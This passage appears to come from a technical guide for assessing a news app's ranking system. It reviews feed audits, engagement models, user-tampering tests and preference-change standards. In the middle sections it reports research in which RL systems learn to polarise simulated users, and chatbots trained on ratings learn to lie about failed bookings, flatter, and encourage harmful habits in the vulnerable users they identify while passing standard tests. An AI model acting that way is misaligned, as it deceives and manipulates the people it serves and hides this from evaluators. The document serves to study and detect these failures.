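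Outsiders cannot check Bier's statement from the code. The anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026) lists what X held back, including the live weights of the neural network that makes the predictions and the way the company builds each user's history. Anyone can see how much a predicted reply counts, but not which posts the network predicts people will reply to. Researchers have had to collect the feeds themselves to learn what the formula favours in practice.

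### Two audits of the feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers built a chronological feed from the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives some of the average differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings varied in the chronological feed.

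| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about own political side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
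| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

People slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, but on politics it satisfied them less than a plain list of recent tweets would have. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their algorithms for retention and that contented users come back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

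The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new top ten also included fewer tweets from political opponents. Adding a survey term to the reward can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

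This audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. It also compared the company's entire ranking system with a chronological list. Such systems usually use both predictions of engagement and rules about quality, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

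In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether X promotes the values its users hold. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person reported their own values on a scale covering 19 values, including tradition, caring and personal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and the researchers calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared each person's ranking of the values with the feed's ranking, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

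Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts did not (−0.15). The latter figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and a preregistered replication found −0.20 and 0.04 respectively. The mismatch for Democrats looks reliable, while the result for Republicans is close to zero in both studies.

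Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that the study found users more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures do not support so broad a claim. The posts people liked matched their values in both parties (0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans), and the posts they reposted matched even better (0.41 and 0.28). Only replies differed, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The study also measured values rather than outrage, and a post about tradition can be calm.

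Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, that X gives those replies a lot of weight, and that the feed then shows them more such posts. Bier's statement supports this, and Bier presumably saw internal data. But the direct evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, and the data on individual behaviour cover 961 labelled actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues also found that engagement across the platform fitted Republicans' values better, so the gap between the parties could partly reflect what is popular on X. They call for a causal test. An earlier study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let participants choose the values their feed should promote. The resulting order did not correlate with the engagement-based order, a milder result than a reversal.

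The news app's assessor can use the design of these audits with better data. Editors label the subject and tone of each day's candidate articles for a sample of readers. The assessor then compares the labels of the top articles in the old ranker's list, the new ranker's list and a chronological list. If stories about political quarrels make up 5% of the candidates but 20% of the new ranker's top ten, the engineers can retrain it several times, leaving out a different reward term each time, to find which term is responsible.

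### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook found before X did that rewarding conversation has side effects. In 2018 it made "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) the objective of its ranking, to favour exchanges between people over passive viewing. Cunningham and colleagues collected results from the company's internal documents. In a holdout test that year, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people on the new system and a group that had stayed on the old one for six months. Effects on whether people found the feed relevant, or saw posts from those important to them, were barely significant at best, even in large samples.

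Facebook later reversed part of the approach for politics. Leaked analyses published by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 showed that civic and health posts that drew a lot of engagement tended to be of low quality. That same year, the company stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments or shares. This shows that the company came to regard a comment on a political post as a different signal from a comment on a friend's holiday photographs, a difference that a single reply weight for every subject in the news app would ignore. The evidence doesn't prove that the 2018 change made political posts worse, since popular posts may have had the same faults before.

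### What people click and what they endorse

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a mathematical model of how this can happen. They compare a feed to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping to stop.

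In the model, a user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 reacts on impulse to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Each item that system 2 wants has an average value of v, and time spent on any item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave but keeps going for as long as the items tempt system 1. Each item does so with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The expected number of items in a session, T, and their expected net value to the user, S, are

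T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those the user went on to consume anyway. If S would be negative, system 2 decides not to open the app, and both figures are zero. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Articles in the feed | q | p | Session length T | Value to the user S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
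| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A dashboard would show the same rise from five articles to nine in the second and third rows, although the user is much better off in one and much worse off in the other. If engineers kept making the articles more tempting, sessions would lengthen to almost ten articles, and then users would suddenly quit. In the model, if more tempting articles are also more valuable, engagement and value can rise together up to a point and diverge only beyond it.

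System 2 decides whether to open the app, which makes return visits look like a better reward here. But it opens the app whenever S is above zero, so a user who gets a value of 1 returns as reliably as one who gets 9, and a ranker rewarded only for return visits would gain nothing by choosing the better articles. Real people probably come back more often to an app that serves them well. The model also leaves out any effect of past reading on later tastes, so it can describe a feed exploiting a weakness users already have but not creating a new one.

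Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one model to predict how much a person would "actually" want to read a news article and another to predict how much the person would "ideally" want to. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants one recommendation, either based on one of these predictions or chosen at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Of those offered the "actual" choice, 52% decided to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the "ideal" one.

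All participants then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had decided. The more tempting "actual" choice had a real benefit, as people who received it enjoyed their article more than those who received the "ideal" choice (4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale). Those with the "ideal" choice felt more strongly that reading it had left them better off (3.91 to 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 to 3.87), and they were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. However, each person read only one article, and the researchers asked about future use but did not observe it.

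Readers may also want qualities in a feed that scores for individual articles can't capture. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, considered the diversity and balance of perspectives across the entire feed, which can be one-sided even when each article is worth reading.

### Why engagement is hard to replace

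Engagement carries information about value. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often. When researchers moved users to such a feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of untrustworthy content in their feeds also rose, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the usual ranking included rules about quality. More time spent does not prove that people are better off, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows, but the decision to return is at least deliberate.

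Workshop participants found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as saving an item, following its author or writing a longer comment, tended to predict retention better than other kinds of engagement. A company could therefore improve its reward without surveying users, for example by giving more weight to saved articles and less to clicks.

Surveys also have problems. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, most answers are 4 or 5, so the ratings barely distinguish a good article from an adequate one. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answer options, up to "absolutely outstanding". The choice of question can also serve the company's purposes. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers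 matched its existing measures of misinformation.

Platforms can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small, very active minority produces most engagement data. Surveys can also change what a feed shows. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

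When a company measures retention can change its conclusion. After YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing several quality terms, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. If the news app had run the same experiment, a reward that stops counting at 30 days might have favoured the clickbait. The assessor can ask whether the company has kept any holdout group long enough to show the later effects.

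## Testing whether the system gains by changing its users

The news app's planned ranker counts return visits for 30 days, so an article shown today can change what a reader wants before the system stops counting. The assessor has to find out whether such changes would increase the system's reward. A calculation with invented numbers shows how they could do so even if nobody intends it.

A feed shows one item at a time, from topic A or topic B. A reader clicks on topic A with probability 0.4, no matter how often it has appeared. For topic B, the probability starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 each time the feed shows the topic, up to 0.7. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the feed shows only one topic.

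| Items shown | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.55 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 12.2 |

A myopic recommender always shows A, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. A recommender that maximizes total clicks over all 20 items shows B and gets about 50% more clicks. It gets slightly fewer clicks than the myopic recommender on the first two items, but its total is equal after five items and higher from the sixth onward.

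Over an endless sequence with a discount factor of γ, B is the better choice if

0.05 × (γ + γ² + … + γ⁸) > 0.1

The right side is B's initial disadvantage, and the left side is the discounted value of the eight increases that take B from 0.3 to 0.7. (A factor of 1/(1 − γ) cancels out.) The left side is 0.097 when γ is 0.67 and 0.101 when γ is 0.68, so the recommender switches from A to B at a value of γ between these two.

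Real readers presumably respond much less than this to a single item, but a longer horizon makes up for a weaker response. With γ at 0.9, B becomes the better choice once each showing raises the click probability by about 0.011. With γ at 0.99, an increase of about 0.001 is enough, which would be very hard to notice in any one reader.

### Tracing the routes from a recommendation to reward

A real feed has too many topics and readers for a calculation like this, but an assessor can still check whether the same route to reward exists. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method that uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with three kinds of node. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a square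 shows what the system knows when it decides.

For the two-topic feed, the diagram starts with a square for the item shown now. One arrow runs from the square to a diamond, the click on that item. Another runs to a circle, the reader's interest in topic B afterwards, and from there an arrow leads to a second diamond, the click on a later item. The route that matters is

item shown now → reader's later interest → click on a later item

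Everitt and colleagues call the gain available along such a route an instrumental control incentive. Informally, a system has this incentive on a variable if it can affect its reward by way of that variable. The exact definition compares two expected rewards. One is the ordinary expected reward U under an optimal policy, given the information pa that the system has when it decides. For the other, the variable X takes the value it would have had after a decision d, while everything else about the actual decision stays the same. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

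E[U with X as it would be after d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Suppose the second item in the two-topic feed is from topic B regardless of the first. A reader who saw A first clicks the second item with probability 0.30. If the same reader had the interest that seeing B first would have produced, the probability would be 0.35. The difference of 0.05 is due entirely to the change in the reader's interest.

Checking this definition directly requires numbers that an assessor rarely has. Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone can rule out such an incentive, which cannot exist unless a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a reward. If there is such a chain, the incentive exists for some possible set of numbers, though perhaps not for the real ones.

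The news app's present ranker passes this check because its training counts only the click on today's article. The planned ranker fails because its training counts return visits over the next 30 days, and today's list can affect those visits by changing the reader's interests. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition, so the present ranker can pass and still change its readers.

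The method also does not compare the strength of different incentives, so a route that gains the system one visit in a million looks the same as one that gains it a visit a week. The assessor also has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. Some laboratory evidence supports the arrow from recommendation to preference. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) found that cues from recommendation systems of varying accuracy influenced people's preferences for songs, particularly when they trusted the system. But song ratings in a laboratory are limited evidence of how a month of news affects political opinions.

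### Two definitions of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a similar diagram for a media feed, with separate circles for the recorded state and for the user's unrecorded interests. Designers want the system to earn reward through the recorded state, for example by finding articles the user will click. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that recommendations will instead change the user's unrecorded interests, which then affect later recorded behaviour and the reward. The reward function itself does not change. A click still earns a reward of 1, so someone who audits only the reward code will find nothing wrong.

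They call user tampering learnable if the system can influence the user's interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. A learnable opportunity may still go unused, for instance because training never finds it. They say the system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its trained policy recommends something different from what a policy trained the same way would recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

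The two-topic feed meets both definitions when the discount factor is 0.9. Tampering is learnable because showing B raises later reward. The trained recommender also exploits tampering, because it shows B but would show A if the probability for B stayed at 0.3.

The definition of exploitation is useful because engineers can turn it into a test. They train the policy on simulated users whose interests respond to the feed, train it again on users whose interests do not, and compare the resulting policies' choices. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for this test, because two training runs of a deep RL system will differ somewhere even under identical conditions. Engineers therefore need several runs of each kind and should look for differences that recur. The definition also covers tampering that may be harmless, such as a feed introducing people to chess because chess players return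 more often, so the assessor has to judge harm separately.

### A simulated feed that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simulation to test whether an RL system would exploit such an opportunity. In each episode, the system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. It observes only how many items from each source it has shown and how many of those the user has clicked, not the user's opinions. The five types of user have these initial click probabilities.

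| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing item, the user becomes more likely to click left-wing items afterwards. The simulation multiplies the probability of clicking them by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the result at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the same way, while centrists' click probabilities do not change.

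For roughly the first quarter of the episode, the trained system mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, which revealed what type of user they were. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing items, although they rarely clicked them. For the rest of the episode, it mainly showed them left-wing items, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists items that matched their existing preferences. The system treated new types of user in the same way, including some with more extreme views than any in its training.

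The treatment of centrists is the best evidence that the system had learned to use the polarising effect. If it had shown right-wing items only to learn about its users, showing them to centrists would have been useful too. But the result depends on a response that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into the simulation before training. They based it on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and they call their version greatly simplified. If they had instead assumed that seeing opposing views makes people more moderate, the system could not have gained anything by polarising them.

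The learning method matters too. Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of state and action and, with enough experience, provably converges on the best policy. They chose it because a neural network might learn a good but suboptimal policy that doesn't change users. Their simulation therefore shows what the best policy would do in a small simulated environment. A deep RL system with noisy data and millions of possible states might not find that policy, and Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning.

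Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained system with a much simpler rule, which recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The rule earned similar reward. They find this alarming, because training repeatedly led to the polarising policy even though others were almost as good. It could equally be reassuring, since a company that can get nearly the same reward without polarising anyone would lose little by forbidding the polarising policy.

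The comparison is inconclusive because the simple rule also polarises people. Ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side. If each multiplied the click probability by 1.2 (an invented figure), three would raise a strong left-wing user's click probability from 0.40 to 0.69. A fairer comparison would use the best policy trained on users who do respond to opposing views, with a ban on showing them opposing items before their preferred ones. The assessor of the news app should ask for such a comparison, because it would measure how much the system loses by not changing its readers.

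In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs. The thesis concerns misuse by a system's owner, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a side effect of rewarding clicks. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current systems.

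### When a myopic system behaves as if it planned ahead

The news app's owner could keep the myopic click predictor to guard against this, but that protection can fail because of how engineers train and select a system. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive to change users hidden, and Krueger and colleagues built small test games to check whether it does.

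In one game, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating costs 0.5 in the current round and adds 1 in the next. The discount factor is zero, so the learner should never cooperate. With an ordinary RL method, it almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to cooperate also received the benefit of its earlier cooperation, so it scored well and was copied. When the population was large, the learners often cooperated, even with the same reward and discount factor.

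Q-learning failed the same test in three of five runs without such selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in those three. The learner usually repeated its previous choice, so its data consisted mostly of cooperation after cooperation, which pays 0, and refusal after refusal, which pays −0.5. As a result, it credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee that a system will behave myopically.

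Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which showing a topic always increased interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. Because the simulation made users change under both methods, only this extra change counts as evidence. The recommenders were small neural networks trained to predict clicks, which are very different from a commercial deep RL system. As a remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they could not benefit later from their choices, worked well in the games but not in the simulated feed.

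Population-based training resembles Pinterest's practice of testing ranking weights for weeks and keeping the best. If the news app kept its click predictor but chose among versions by 30-day return visits, that selection could likewise favor versions that change readers. With only a few versions the effect is probably weak, since small populations failed the tests less often, but it could grow if automated tools tried hundreds.

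The assessor can ask for a test of this kind on the app's own training code. In the test, the choice that increases later clicks should always have a lower chance of an immediate click. The two-topic feed is unsuitable because a myopic recommender that happened to show B three times would then prefer it, at 0.45, without planning. Suppose instead that readers click an ordinary article with a probability of 0.4 and an alarming one with a probability of 0.3, but showing the alarming one raises the chance of a click on any next item by 0.2. A myopic recommender should choose the alarming article only while exploring, whereas one that looks ahead should choose it if its discount factor is above 0.5. If the app's supposedly myopic ranker learns to show alarming articles in this test, something in the training or selection process is rewarding it for later clicks.

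### Evidence from chatbots

Test games and tables of values are very different from large neural networks that interact with people. Chatbots provide closer evidence because developers have begun to train them on user ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small language model that had already been through safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one scenario, the chatbot failed to book a ticket, but the user could not see this, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. Both behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training.

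Because not all real users would reward such advice, Williams and colleagues repeated the habit scenario with a user population in which only 2% could be won over by harmful means. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

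Most of these results involve weaknesses that the users already had, but one scenario comes closer to tampering. A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks for advice. In the simulation, users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The reward here comes from a change in the user, although Williams and colleagues admit that the scenario is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. The study is good evidence that a neural network will learn to identify and exploit the users who reward bad behaviour, but little evidence that longer planning makes this worse.

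Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking. An assessor who tests only for the behaviour that engineers tried to remove may miss the harmful behaviour that replaces it.

Evidence from real users is less dramatic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It was more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies,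 up from 0.7%, sometimes repeatedly, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The training had increased hearts without giving people more of what hearts were supposed to represent. The test did not examine whether the users had changed.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI completed the update's release on 25 April 2025 and began its full withdrawal on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. The new version also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before launch, automated tests looked good and users who tried the update liked it. Some expert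 testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, people who tried this version before launch were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI used that measure to choose between versions and, as far as its account goes, did not train the model on it. The finding still matters for the news app, because a reward for return visits would have favoured the version that OpenAI had to withdraw.

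In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help if the company asks people directly or if they eventually tire of flattery, but it will not help if the company infers satisfaction from return visits and people keep returning to be flattered. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI still treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that the product is useful.

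The episode does not establish that ChatGPT changed what its users wanted, since many people liked flattery before they used a chatbot. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. These users may have grown attached to its manner over time or wanted such a manner all along. Telling which would require a comparison group that used a different model.

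### What carries over to feeds

Williams and colleagues point out that developers train recommenders much like the chatbots in their study, by releasing a system and retraining it on users' responses or by using simulated users. A news app also has detailed records of each reader, so its ranker could learn to treat a small group differently as readily as the chatbot did. The assessor should therefore break results down by type of reader. If the new ranker doubled the number of political quarrels for 2% of readers and changed nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 2%.

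But a feed has less influence than a chatbot at any one moment. A chatbot can write whatever will please a particular person, while the news app has to choose from existing articles, and its readers don't ask it for advice about drugs or smoking. The app would have to influence readers through many small choices over weeks, and the chatbot studies provide the least evidence about that kind of influence.

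Nobody has yet shown publicly that a deployed feed tampers with its users. Researchers would have to show that the feed changed what people wanted, compared with similar people on a different ranker, and that the change increased the feed's later reward. They would also have to show that the policy would have made other choices if the change had not increased its reward. Outsiders may be able to measure changes in users, but they cannot retrain a company's policy. Companies could do both, but the tests they publish are usually too short. Rawat notes that the YouTube paper plots five days of live results and does not compare earlier and later versions of the policy. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that feeds do not tamper with their users.

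For the news app, the most informative test before launch is to train the planned ranker on simulated readers several times, each time varying how strongly they respond to what they read. At zero, nothing the app shows affects a reader's later interests. The engineers then increase the strength until the policy gives up short-term visits to change readers. They can run this test without knowing the true strength, but they need a forecast of it to interpret the results. If the policy changes only when simulated readers respond ten times as strongly as real ones seem to, the system is unlikely to gain from this kind of tampering. If it changes at a strength that is plausible for real readers, the owner has a reason to redesign the reward or to use a method such as path-specific objectives, which train a system to ignore any gain from changing its users.

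## Deciding which changes in users count as harm

Suppose the tests show that the news app's planned ranker gains when its readers become more interested in politics. The assessor still does not know whether that is bad. Every feed changes its users, often in ways they welcome. People open a news app to learn things, and sometimes they come to care about a subject that used to bore them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preference change an externality of changing behaviour, and an externality can be good or bad. The assessor should choose a standard for harm before measuring anything, because once the results are in, it is too easy to pick whichever standard gives the answer the company wants.

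### One reader and five standards

Nora, an invented reader, chooses sport, food and local news when she installs a news app, and asks for little politics. A year later she reads four political articles a day, can explain the council's budget and has joined a party. She has also stopped speaking to a cousin who supports the other side. She says she is glad she became interested in politics.

Nora asked for little politics on her sign-up form, which she filled in before she knew much about the council. If we judge the feed by those initial preferences, it has failed her. But this standard would also count most education as harm. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object that people change without anyone manipulating them and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed.

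*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Judged by her later preferences, nothing is wrong. Judging a feed this way has the same problem, because the feed helped to form the preferences of the person who now approves of it, and any change would count as harmless if it converted the user thoroughly enough.

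A third standard is whether Nora would endorse the change on reflection. Brown builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents may want to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, yet wish she were a painter. Nora's interest in politics passes this standard if she approves of it, and fails if she reads about politics every evening out of a habit she wishes she didn't have. Her clicks look the same in both cases.

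A feed can also mislead users as they reflect. In one of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives, although the feed may have chosen the content because of where she lives. Nora might likewise have decided she is a political person because the app kept showing her politics, when it was showing everyone in her town the same articles. Brown thinks feeds can also teach people something true about themselves, but that users need to know why they see an item to tell whether what it suggests about them is true.

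The harder problem is that Nora reflects with the values she has now. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people want some changes in their preferences, whether or not a recommender caused them, so a system has to know their preferences about their preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Approval both times would be good evidence that the change was not harmful. Nora would reject the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, so somebody would have to decide which answer counts. The wording and order of the questions can also change the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review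 research in which this happened because people formed their preferences while answering.

The fourth standard compares Nora with how she would have changed without the recommender. If an election would have drawn her into politics anyway, the feed is responsible only for the difference. The "safe shifts" measure used in forecasting starts from this idea. But "without the recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all, and each gives a different answer. Even a random feed is not neutral. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites research showing that people tend to follow random recommendations closely. The comparison also measures how much the feed influenced Nora, not whether that influence was good. If her friends would otherwise have drawn her into a conspiracy forum, a feed that kept her out of it would count as a large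 influence even though it helped her.

Finally, the assessor could measure Nora's welfare directly, through her sleep, anxiety, friendships and knowledge, whatever she thinks of the change. One of these can improve while another gets worse. In a trial before the 2018 US election, cited by Kanwal and Tran, people who left Facebook reported greater well-being but followed the news less. An assessor who counted only reported well-being would judge leaving to be beneficial and miss the second effect. Somebody therefore has to choose the components of welfare and their weights, and the app's existing data may not help much. Khosrowi and Beck question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

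No single standard handles Nora's case well, but the assessor can at least record the size of a change separately from its effect on the reader. Nora's interests could change a lot without harming her, or change only slightly while she loses sleep. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* makes this distinction in its mathematical model, which calculates opinion drift and user utility separately.

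### When a system can change the person who judges it

Carroll and colleagues examined the same difficulty mathematically. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Theirs, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action affects both the next outside state s and the next cognitive state, through the transition probability

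T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

One version of a person can therefore rate a recommendation as good while another rates it as bad. In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob rate these actions as follows.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
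|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts once a day for 30 days and Bob starts in his natural state. If Bob rates each day as he is that day, showing him conspiracy theories every day scores −100 + 29 × 100 = 2,800, while leaving him alone scores 300. If the original Bob rates every day, the totals are −3,000 and 300. If Bob as he is at the end rates every day, the totals are 3,000 and 300. Which policy scores higher therefore depends on which version of Bob does the rating, and the calculation can't determine which version to use.

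RL recommenders in effect use the first method, because they count each click or visit when it happens, from the user as they are at that moment. The news app's planned ranker would do the same. With Bob's numbers, influence starts to increase total reward at a horizon of three days. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for cases with two cognitive states where the user cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal, however much reward the system loses at first.

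They compared eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise, and found a flaw in each.

| Notion | Whose rating counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays off |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converting Bob pays off even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views, or lead people into lives they come to dislike |
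| Natural shifts reward | The person as he or she would have become without the system | Cannot aim for anything better than that path, and can still influence people badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter the natural path | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
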